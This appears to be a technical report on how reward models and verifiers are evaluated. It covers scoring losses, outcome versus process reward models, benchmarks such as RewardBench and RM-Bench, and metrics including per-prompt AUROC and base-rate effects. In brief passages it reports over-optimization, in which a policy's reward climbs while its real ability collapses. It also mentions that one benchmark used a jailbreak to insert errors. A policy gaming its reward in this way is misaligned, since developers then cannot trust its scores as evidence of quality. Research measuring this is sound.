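# Evaluating reward models as guides to generation beyond their discrimination accuracy

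## Reward models and the uses made of their scores

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a score, usually a single number, for how good the response is. Developers use these scores as a substitute for human judgement because a reward model can score every response produced during training, while paying people to read them all would be too expensive. Most reward models are themselves language models. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual construction, in which a small extra layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a number.

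The language model that produces the responses is the *policy*, or generator. The term comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, and means the rule that picks the next action. For a language model, the action is the next piece of text. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each line of a solution as one action, so its policy takes a maths problem plus the lines written so far and produces the next line.

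A *verifier* is a reward model whose score is meant to indicate whether a response is correct, a narrower question than whether people like it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses "verifier" for any check that rules a final answer correct or incorrect, including a program that compares the answer with a known solution. A learned verifier doesn't need a known solution, but its estimate of correctness can be wrong.

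### Where the scores come from

For most requests no answer key exists. One summary may be better than another, but people who try to put numbers on the quality give inconsistent ones, which is the reason *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives for showing them two outputs and asking only which is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set out a recipe that many later developers follow. Hired labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and every pair within a ranking became a training example, so a ranking of nine supplied 36 of them. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training drives down, is

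$$
\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}
$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the response that the labeler chose, $y_r$ the one the labeler rejected, and $r$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, this is the chance that a person prefers $y_c$. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 3 about 95%. The loss is large when the reward model has the pair the wrong way round and close to zero when the chosen response is already far ahead, so training works hardest on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

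The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it treats scores of 7 and 6 the same as scores of 1 and 0. The InstructGPT developers therefore had to shift all their scores by a constant before RL so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. Both responses in a pair also answer the same prompt, so training does not determine how scores on different prompts compare. The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the project's reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had not trained on about 70% of the time.

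When answers can be checked, developers can label each response right or wrong instead of collecting comparisons. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, did this with GSM8K, their set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a generator, marked a solution right if its final answer was right, and trained a verifier to output the probability that a solution is correct. The cross-entropy loss penalises a low probability on a solution labelled right and a high probability on one labelled wrong. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, the verifier's score can be interpreted on its own, since four in five solutions that score 0.8 should be right, whatever the problem.

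The labels take almost no effort to produce, but they record only whether the final answer is correct. A solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning therefore enters the training set labeled as correct.

### One solution, scored two ways

That weakness is the usual argument for scoring the steps as well. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives one score to a finished output, and its training labels describe the end result. A *process reward model* (PRM) gives a score to each step. One of the GSM8K problems has Beth baking four batches of cookies, two dozen to the batch, and sharing them equally among 16 people. How many does each person eat? Suppose that a policy writes:

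1. Four batches of 2 dozen make 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies.
2. There are 12 in a dozen, so that is 8 × 12 = 98 cookies.
3. 98 / 16 = 6, so each person eats 6.

The final answer, 6, is correct, but only because two errors cancel. The solution gives 8 × 12 as 98 instead of 96, then gives 98 / 16 as 6, which is also wrong. Training on final answers labels this solution "right", and a well-trained ORM might score it 0.9. A PRM might score the three steps 0.97, 0.05 and 0.10. (All scores in this example are invented.) To rank whole solutions, a developer must combine the step scores into one. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply them to get the probability that every step is correct, which here is about 0.005. If the arithmetic were corrected, step scores of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.98 would multiply to 0.93.

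Real ORMs do not always behave like the one in the example. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that the predictions of an ORM trained only on final-answer labels agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the final-answer labels themselves. Their ORM might well have given the 98 a lower score. They warn that the effect may be specific to GSM8K.

The two types are also less distinct in practice than in their definitions. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier to make a prediction after every token (a word or fragment of a word), giving each token the label of the finished solution. This eventually worked better than making a single prediction. The verifier is still an ORM because every label describes the final answer. Lightman and colleagues use the prediction at the last token as the ORM's score. The predictions at earlier tokens estimate the chance that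 an unfinished solution will reach a correct answer.

PRMs differ in what a step label means. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake, defined as a step that contains incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues had labelers call each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering cases such as a valid step that is a poor idea, and did not train on any step after the first incorrect one. In the cookie problem, step 3 would therefore be a training example for Uesato and colleagues' PRM but not for Lightman and colleagues' PRM.

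Human-supplied step labels are expensive. Uesato and colleagues obtained 1,560 annotated solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions and released them as PRM800K.

### Selecting, steering and training

The simplest way to use scores is to pick the output with the highest one. At test time, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each problem, ranked them with the verifier and returned the top one. This is *best-of-N*, with N equal to 100. The verifier scores only finished solutions to the same problem from the same generator, and the outcome depends entirely on which solution it ranks first. The order of the other 99 makes no difference, so a wrong solution with the highest score is returned even if the verifier ranks the rest perfectly. Uesato and colleagues reduce this dependence a little for problems with short answers by adding up the scores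 of all samples that share a final answer and choosing the answer with the largest total, so the size of the scores matters as well as their order.

A developer can also use the scores while the output is still being generated. In one procedure, Uesato and colleagues had the policy propose 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and repeated this until the solution gave a final answer or reached 15 steps. Here the reward model scores prefixes, the parts of an output written so far, and the candidates in each round differ only in their last step. A bad choice is also much harder to undo, because every later candidate builds on it, however accurately the reward model ranks those candidates.

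Other procedures reduce this risk. Beam search keeps several prefixes at once, and tree search can return to an earlier branch. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) classes both as hybrids of parallel sampling and step-by-step construction. With these procedures, however, the reward model has to rank prefixes that took different routes to the answer and may be at different stages. Using the scores more often also does not guarantee a better result. When Uesato and colleagues chose after each step at test time, the final-answer error was 1 to 2% higher than when they chose among complete solutions.

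In RL the scores change the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes the update as ordinary language-model training on the policy's own responses, with each response weighted in proportion to its reward. Many RL methods first subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the reward the policy could expect on that prompt, which Lambert describes estimating with a second learned model, the value function. Responses that score above the baseline then become more likely and those below it less likely, and the change is stronger the further the score is from the baseline. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, stress that a ranking of responses does not show this distance.

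InstructGPT's training also penalized drift from the starting policy to limit *over-optimization*, the point at which raising the score further stops improving true quality or lowers it. Process scores can supply a separate reward at each step, but according to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), most popular RL frameworks give one reward to the entire response.

Some training methods fall between selection and RL. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, list data selection as a separate use. Developers generate many responses with the policy, keep the ones with the highest scores, and fine-tune the policy on those. The expert iteration of Uesato and colleagues repeats this process. As in selection, the result depends on which responses score highest, but a badly chosen response now does lasting damage because the policy learns to write more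 like it.

### Discrimination and guidance

*Discrimination* is how well a reward model's scores separate right or preferred outputs from wrong or rejected ones on a fixed test set. Benchmarks usually report it as pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the better output gets the higher score. *Guidance* is the use of scores to decide what a policy generates, what a developer keeps and what training reinforces.

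The two can involve quite different outputs. An output is *on-policy* if it comes from the policy that the reward model will guide, and *off-policy* if it comes from another model or from a person, so the same text can be on-policy for one model and off-policy for another. The solutions in PRM800K are on-policy for the GPT-4-based generator that wrote them and off-policy for every other language model. They are not a random sample even of that generator's outputs, because Lightman and colleagues picked wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly, which they considered the most useful for improving it.

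The policy changes during RL, so responses that were on-policy at the start can be off-policy by the end. As a remedy, the InstructGPT paper describes collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and retraining the reward model, but most of its comparisons came from policies that had not yet been through RL. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on an off-policy benchmark may mislead when the benchmark's prompts or outputs differ substantially from those the reward model will score during RL.

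*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers fit the reward to comparisons but then use it to train an agent, and that this mismatch may lead to suboptimal policies. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which are language models that write out a judgement instead of returning only a number. They had comparable accuracy on three benchmarks of response pairs, and each supervised the RL training of the same smaller policy under the same set-up. The reward climbed steadily in both runs. On separate tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Reward models with similar accuracy can therefore produce policies of different quality, though a comparison of two reward models on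 one policy cannot show how common this is. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the policy it produces the "proxy gap".

A test set measures whether a reward model ranks given examples correctly. Selection, steering and training use the model's scores to make decisions about outputs that were not chosen in advance and that the scores help determine. It is unclear how well ranking accuracy predicts performance in these three uses, and whether it predicts each equally well.

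Evaluating a reward model involves error rates, and in this report "positive" always means correct. A verifier accepts an output or step when its score passes some threshold, so a true positive is a correct output or step that the verifier accepts, and a false positive is an incorrect one that it accepts. Researchers who build tools for finding mistakes could just as naturally count a detected mistake as the positive case, which would change the meaning of every rate.

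## Measuring how well a reward model ranks finished outputs

Most tests of reward models look only at the order of the scores, so unlike error rates, their results don't depend on a threshold. The tester collects outputs of known quality, runs the reward model on each, and counts how often the better output gets the higher score. These tests take little compute. The benchmark in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took about eight minutes to run on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters. Testing the same model as a guide takes more compute, because it requires generating many outputs with a policy or training one.

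### Four ways to score a ranking

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better output higher, and random guessing gives 50%. It ignores how far apart the two scores are. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B score three answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, got 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" got 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66. Pairing the correct answer with each wrong one gives one success and one failure. The success counts as much as one with a ten-point margin, although its margin of 0.01 gives a preference probability barely above one half under the Bradley-Terry formula.

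*Best-of-K accuracy* uses items with one right output, $y^c$, and K − 1 wrong ones, $y^r_1$ to $y^r_{K-1}$. The reward model passes an item only if the right output beats every wrong one. Over $M$ items,

$$
\text{best-of-}K\text{ accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{K-1}\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y^c_i) > r(x_i, y^r_{i,j})\big]
$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With K = 2 this is pairwise accuracy. Chance is 1/K, because under random scoring each of the K outputs is equally likely to come top. The measure is a closer match to best-of-N selection than pairwise accuracy is.

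Reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can differ widely in best-of-K accuracy. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of the pairs correctly on items with one right and three wrong outputs, so that it misranks 0.9 pairs per item on average. If it misranks all three pairs on every item it fails, it fails 30% of the items, and its best-of-four accuracy is 70%. If it misranks only one pair on each, it fails 90% of them, and its best-of-four accuracy is 10%. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of this kind. On its harmlessness tests, Gemini-1.5-pro and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct had pairwise accuracies of 66.1% and 67.1%, but Gemini passed only 29.9% of the best-of-N items and Mixtral 49.1%.

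*Rank correlation* suits test sets whose outputs are graded on more than two levels. One version, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so it runs from −1 for a reversed ranking through 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect one. Every pair has the same weight. With ten outputs, which make 45 pairs, swapping the two best lowers tau from 1 to about 0.96, and so does swapping the two worst. Only the first swap affects best-of-10, which would then return the second-best output.

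*AUROC* applies to outputs labelled right or wrong. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right output scores above a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$
\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{+}n_{-}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{+}}\sum_{j=1}^{n_{-}}\Big(\mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = s_j]\Big)
$$

Here $s_i$ runs over the scores of the $n_+$ right outputs and $s_j$ over those of the $n_-$ wrong ones. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Because AUROC covers every threshold, it doesn't identify which one to use or measure the accuracy at that threshold, which also depends on the base rate.

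All four measures depend only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gaps between them. They therefore suit best-of-N, which also uses only the order, better than RL. RL updates also depend on the gaps, and the spread of scores over a policy's outputs affects how fast the policy learns.

### How the main benchmarks work

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The score is pairwise accuracy, averaged over sections for chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, plus a section of older preference data at half weight. In the easiest chat subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses and Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. The hard chat section includes trick pairs in which the rejected response looks polished but answers a slightly different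 prompt. The maths pairs compare a human-written reference solution with a wrong one from a language model, and the coding pairs compare a correct program with a buggy one. The best model in the paper scored 89.0 overall, and several models already scored 98% or more on chat.

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to remove two clues that such pairs can contain, the writer's identity and the writing style. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses, both good and bad, though the harmful ones in the safety section come from an uncensored Llama model. For maths and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly on each problem and kept one right and one wrong answer. For chat, they inserted factual errors into good answers using a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its training discourages. They then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting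 such as headings and bullet points.

Three chosen and three rejected versions give nine comparisons per prompt. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), the chosen response has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" comparisons, the styles match in the three "normal" ones, and the rejected response is more elaborate in the three "hard" ones. A reward model that always preferred elaborate writing would get 100% on easy comparisons and 0% on hard ones. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average in 2024, got 89.0% on easy, 74.7% on normal and 46.6% on hard comparisons. The average of all nine can hide this bias. BTRM-Qwen2-7B and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct averaged 64.9% and 64.8%, but BTRM-Qwen2-7B favours elaborate writing, falling from 90.7% on easy comparisons to 34.5% on hard ones, while SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct leans towards concise writing, rising from 57.5% to 69.4%.

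Recent reward models do better on the hard comparisons. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning when a case seems difficult scores 68.5% on them and 76.4% on average. RewardBench and RM-Bench can also rank models in opposite orders. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 93.8 on RewardBench without the older preference data and 67.3 on RM-Bench, while the paper's own generative reward model, STEP-GRM-8B, scores 87.2 and 75.7.

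RMB covers more kinds of request. Zhou and colleagues sorted prompts from real users into 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, and collected responses from 14 language models. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features a good response should have, then graded each response on a five-point scale. The researchers paired responses with different grades, leaving out pairs whose grades were 2.5 points or more apart because the choice would have been too easy. This produced more than 18,000 pairs. Each best-of-N list contains a winner and at least two responses with lower grades. GPT-4o had the best overall score, 73.8%. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4, which matched human annotators on 75.4% of sampled helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of sampled harmlessness pairs. A reward model that judged exactly as people do would therefore score well below 100%.

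RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, mainly uses a best-of-four format, with one right response and three wrong ones per prompt in five of its six domains. Most of its 1,865 prompts are questions that people had asked chatbots and that no earlier benchmark had used. In one domain, the response must obey a constraint that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter "u". In another, called focus, a language model writes the wrong responses by answering a slightly altered prompt, so they are fluent but answer the wrong question. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the top score in 2025, 84.1%, with 98.4% on focus but 66.3% on the constraints.

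Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires the preferred response to outscore three others instead of one, but the format can't explain all of it. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gets about 6.2% of RewardBench's pairs wrong. If it had the same error rate on each of the three pairs in a best-of-four item, it would fail at most 3 × 6.2 = 18.6% of the items and score at least 81.4%. It scored 75.8%, so the comparisons must also be harder.

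The sixth domain, *ties*, is meant to account for the gaps between scores as well as their order. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a reward model has no good reason to prefer one of them strongly. The domain's score combines two checks: every right answer must score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. Suppose that "red" scores 5, "violet" 2, the other colours of the rainbow something in between, and "brown" 1.5. The order is perfect, so AUROC is 1, but the right answers differ by up to 3 points, while "violet" beats "brown" by only 0.5. In RL, such scores would push a policy towards saying "red" harder than they push it away from saying "brown". A model can have this fault and still do well on other domains. For example, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B got 96.6% on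 focus and 67.4% on ties.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model ranks responses according to what a particular user wants, whereas the benchmarks above all treat a response as good or bad for everybody. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four acceptable responses that differ in traits such as formality, length and technicality. Another model wrote four prompts, each making a different response the right one. For example, the terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while the chatty one suits a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ranked the four responses in the same order for every prompt would get exactly 50% of the pairs and 25% of the best-of-four choices right, so favoring long or polished text regardless of the prompt gives no advantage.

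Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the best pairwise accuracy on RMGAP, at 69.97%, and a best-of-four accuracy of 49.16%. The much larger Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four responses, scored 69.77% and 49.27%. Zhou and Li also worded each prompt in three ways and checked whether the full ranking stayed the same. It stayed the same 58% of the time for the Skywork model and 16% of the time for Qwen3-235B. Consistency alone doesn't show that a ranking is good, since a reward model that always gave the same order would score 100%. *reWordBench* (2025) reports similar fragility on other test sets, where small changes to the inputs that preserve their meaning or the correct ranking push the accuracy of some leading reward models significantly below chance.

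How a benchmark treats ties can also affect a model's score. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rating responses one at a time, ranked 43.8% of RMGAP's pairs correctly and picked the right response out of four 20.0% of the time, both below chance. RMGAP counts a tie as a failure because it requires the right response to score strictly higher. Malik and colleagues observe that language models often give several responses the same rating, and they award half a point when two responses share the top rating. The low RMGAP figures may therefore reflect coarse ratings more than wrong preferences.

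### Ranking within one prompt

All five benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt. Pooling outputs labelled right or wrong across prompts and computing a single AUROC can be badly misleading.

In a simple example, a policy generates ten outputs for each of two prompts. Prompt A is easy for the policy, and 8 outputs are right and 2 are wrong. Prompt B is hard, and 2 are right and 8 are wrong. A verifier gives every output for A a score of 0.9 and every output for B a score of 0.1. Pooling the outputs gives 10 right and 10 wrong, which make 100 right-wrong pairs. The right output scores higher in the 8 × 8 = 64 pairs where it comes from A and the wrong one comes from B. It scores lower in the 2 × 2 = 4 pairs where it comes from B and the wrong one comes from A. The other 32 pairs are ties because both outputs are for the same prompt, and each tie counts half. The pooled AUROC is therefore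 (64 + 16)/100 = 0.80. Accuracy with a threshold of 0.5 is also 0.80, because the verifier correctly accepts the 8 right outputs for A and correctly rejects the 8 wrong ones for B.

The verifier's scores reflect how hard each prompt is, but they are useless for choosing between outputs. Within each prompt, every output has the same score, so AUROC is 0.5 and best-of-N picks at random. Whatever N is, it returns a correct output 80% of the time on A and 20% on B, an average of 50%, the same as a single sample.

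A second verifier could have the opposite problem. Suppose it gives right outputs for A a score of 0.3 and wrong ones 0.2, and right outputs for B a score of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8. It ranks outputs perfectly within each prompt but scores those for B, the hard prompt, far too high.

| | First verifier | Second verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Pooled accuracy, threshold 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
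| AUROC within each prompt | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Share of prompts answered correctly, choosing among all ten outputs | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A developer who went by the pooled figures would pick the verifier that can't select and discard the one that selects perfectly.

The problem gets worse as the number of prompts grows. With 500 prompts that each have five right and five wrong outputs, only one in 500 right-wrong pairs comes from a single prompt. The pooled AUROC then depends almost entirely on comparisons between outputs for different prompts, which best-of-N never makes.

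Preference training does not determine how scores compare across prompts. If we add to every score a quantity $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, the training loss and pairwise accuracy on a benchmark stay the same, but the pooled AUROC can take almost any value. Some reward models contain such a term by construction. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the trained policy's probabilities then imply a reward for each response. The formula for this reward includes a term that depends only on the prompt, and Liu and colleagues note that it can be omitted when comparing responses to the same prompt.

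The remedy is to compute AUROC for each prompt separately and average the results. This leaves out prompts whose outputs are all right or all wrong, since they contain no right-wrong pairs, but selecting among those outputs couldn't change whether the chosen answer is right anyway. Comparisons between prompts do matter for some decisions. For example, a developer who wants to show users only answers above a certain score needs scores that mean the same thing on every prompt.

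### Where the test outputs come from

Even when a reward model ranks outputs for the same prompt, its accuracy can depend on who wrote them. If a strong model writes the better response and a weak one the worse, the reward model can rank them correctly by detecting the strong model's style. This is Liu and colleagues' main complaint about earlier benchmarks. RewardBench's maths pairs are an extreme case, because a reward model that simply gave higher scores to human writing would get all of them right.

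The results suggest that such clues matter. RewardBench and RM-Bench both take chat prompts from the chatbot test AlpacaEval and coding problems from HumanEvalPack. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the reward model ArmoRM scores 96.9 on chat and 97.3 on reasoning in RewardBench. In RM-Bench it scores 67.8 on chat, 57.5 on maths and 53.1 on code, the last two not far above guessing. RM-Bench's style traps explain some of the fall, but probably not all. Even on comparisons with matched styles, none of the 20 models with the highest averages in the original RM-Bench paper scored above 74.7%.

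Comparing responses from different models isn't a problem in itself, though. For the factuality domain of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues compared items whose four responses came from one model with items that drew on several, and found no clear difference in difficulty. The same pool of models supplied both the right and the wrong responses, so recognizing which model wrote a response would have helped little in judging whether it was right. It helps a reward model's score when the model that wrote a response correlates with the label. RMB may have this problem, because its 14 models range from the top to the bottom of the public leaderboards and Zhou and colleagues prioritized pairs from different models.

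The kind of mistake in the wrong output also matters. In the same factuality experiments, reward models detected errors more easily when a model had been instructed to make them than when models made them naturally. The final version mixes the two kinds because natural errors alone would have left too few items. RM-Bench's chat section relies on inserted errors, so its figures may overstate how well a reward model would detect a policy's natural errors.

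Obviously bad outputs in a test set can greatly inflate a reward model's score. Suppose a reward model ranks the right output above an obviously bad one 99% of the time and above a plausible wrong one 60% of the time. On a test set where 80% of the wrong outputs are obviously bad, its pairwise accuracy is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 60% ≈ 91%. A competent policy writes few obviously bad outputs, so if it produces all the candidates, accuracy will be close to 60%.

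A reward model's rankings also depend partly on its base model, the language model its developers started from. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and each family of reward models ranked the outputs of its own base model, or of close relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models did. This bias was slight but persisted when they separated the reward models by training data. It can raise a reward model's score on a test set where its relatives wrote most of the right answers, and lower it where they wrote the wrong ones.

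None of the five benchmarks can contain the outputs of every policy that a reward model might guide. The most direct check is to build a small test set from the policy's own outputs, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4o for maths and code. The developer samples several outputs per prompt, checks them, and keeps the prompts that have both right and wrong ones. The right and wrong outputs then come from the same model, with a similar typical length and style, and the mistakes are the kind the reward model will have to score in use. However, this method requires new labels for every policy, and more labels during RL as training changes the policy's outputs.

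## How the share of right and wrong examples changes the score

A developer who builds a test set from a policy's own outputs still has to decide what share of them should be right. This share, called the *base rate*, affects several common measures of a verifier's accept-or-reject verdicts, but not AUROC, which compares each right output with each wrong one.

### Which measures move with the base rate

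Three numbers describe a verifier's verdicts on a test set: the base rate $p$, the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). The true negative rate (TNR) is 1 − FPR. *Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are correct:

$$
\text{accuracy} = p\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\text{TNR}
$$

Overall accuracy is an average of the verifier's accuracy on right examples (the true positive rate, TPR) and on wrong ones (the true negative rate, TNR), weighted by the share of each in the test set. *Balanced accuracy* weights the two equally, so it is (TPR + TNR)/2 whatever the base rate, which is the share of right examples. *Precision* is the share of accepted examples that are right. It falls as the base rate falls, because the verifier has more wrong examples to accept by mistake.

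Two measures are called F1. Ordinary F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR (often called "recall"). The harmonic mean of $a$ and $b$ is $2ab/(a+b)$, which is closer to the smaller number than the plain average is. ProcessBench, which asks verifiers to find the first wrong step in a maths solution, uses "F1" for the harmonic mean of accuracy on right solutions and accuracy on faulty ones. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, call the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR "balanced F1" to avoid the confusion. Balanced F1 doesn't use precision, so it doesn't change with the base rate.

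Like AUROC, the *area under the precision-recall curve* covers every threshold. The curve plots precision against TPR as the threshold falls. Random scoring gives an area roughly equal to the base rate, so an area of 0.75 is barely better than chance when 73% of the items are right but far better when 14% are.

Those two percentages are close to the real ones for PRM800K. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.1% of its steps are right but only 14.2% of its full solutions are. The share is lower for solutions because one wrong step makes a whole solution wrong, while the steps before it still count as right. If each step of a ten-step solution had an independent 90% chance of being right, only about 35% of solutions ($0.9^{10}$) would be right. Because Lightman and colleagues favoured convincing wrong solutions, 14.2% is not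 an estimate of how often their generator succeeded.

A verifier that accepts everything would get the following results on PRM800K:

| Measure | Moves with the base rate? | Steps (73.1% right) | Full solutions (14.2% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | 73.1% | 14.2% |
| Precision | Yes | 73.1% | 14.2% |
| Ordinary F1 | Yes | 84.5% | 24.9% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Yes | 0.731 | 0.142 |
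| Balanced accuracy | No | 50% | 50% |
| Balanced F1 | No | 0% | 0% |
| AUROC | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of the measures compared here, ordinary F1 gives the highest score, 84.5%, to a verifier that accepts every step. On full solutions, a verifier that rejects every one has an accuracy of 85.8%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem that a model can do well overall but badly on the rare class, which is often the one that matters. In PRM800K, the rare class is wrong steps when a verifier judges steps, and right solutions when it judges whole solutions.

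The "No" entries in the table hold only if the proportions of right and wrong items change but the kinds of items in each group stay the same. If the new wrong items are harder to spot, TNR falls, and so does every measure that uses it.

### Working out precision

Suppose that a verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2. Out of 1,000 outputs with a base rate of 0.8, 800 are right and the verifier accepts 720 of them. It also accepts 40 of the 200 wrong ones. Of the 760 outputs it accepts, 720 are right, which is 95%. In general, the accepted right items make up a share TPR·$p$ of the whole set and the accepted wrong items a share FPR·$(1-p)$, so

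$$
\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}
$$

The same verifier looks very different as the base rate falls:

| Base rate | Precision | Ordinary F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 95% | 92% | 88% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.50 | 82% | 86% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 32% | 81% | 85% | 85% |

When only 5% of outputs are right, four in five of the outputs that the verifier accepts are wrong, even though it still rejects 80% of wrong outputs. This happens because wrong outputs are so common that the 20% it accepts outnumber all the right ones. Accuracy hardly changes, because most of the verifier's decisions are now correct rejections.

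The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. Dividing the share of accepted items that are right by the share that are wrong gives

$$
\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}\times\frac{p}{1-p}
$$

An acceptance by this verifier multiplies the odds that an output is right by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, whatever the base rate. Because the TPR is already high, lowering the FPR can increase this ratio much more than raising the TPR can. At the lowest base rate, raising the TPR from 0.9 to 1 would lift precision from 19% to 21%, while halving the FPR would lift it to 32%. Reaching 90% precision at that base rate would require an FPR of about 0.005. Agrawal and colleagues use this formula to derive a limit on what repeated sampling can achieve with an accept-or-reject verifier.

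### Measured bias towards acceptance

Many verifiers have both a high TPR and a high FPR, so they accept most of their inputs. Agrawal and colleagues list both rates for five verifiers on PRMBench, a benchmark of solutions into which a language model has inserted errors. They report a precision of 89.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which implies that about 86% of the steps are right. The last three columns below follow from the published rates and that base rate.

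| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 86% | 63% | 46% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 85% | 58% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 79% | 71% | 68% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 79% | 67% | 63% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| (Accepting every step) | 100% | 0% | 86% | 50% | 0% |

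The two most accurate verifiers also accept the most wrong steps and have the lowest balanced F1 scores. Neither is noticeably more accurate than a verifier that accepts every step.

GenPRM-7B is the exception, rejecting almost half of the right steps, but its figures may depend on how the researchers ran it. Agrawal and colleagues give it a PRMScore of 50.5 on PRMBench, while *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.4 on the same benchmark. PRMScore, the benchmark's summary figure, is the average of the ordinary F1 for right steps and the equivalent for wrong steps.

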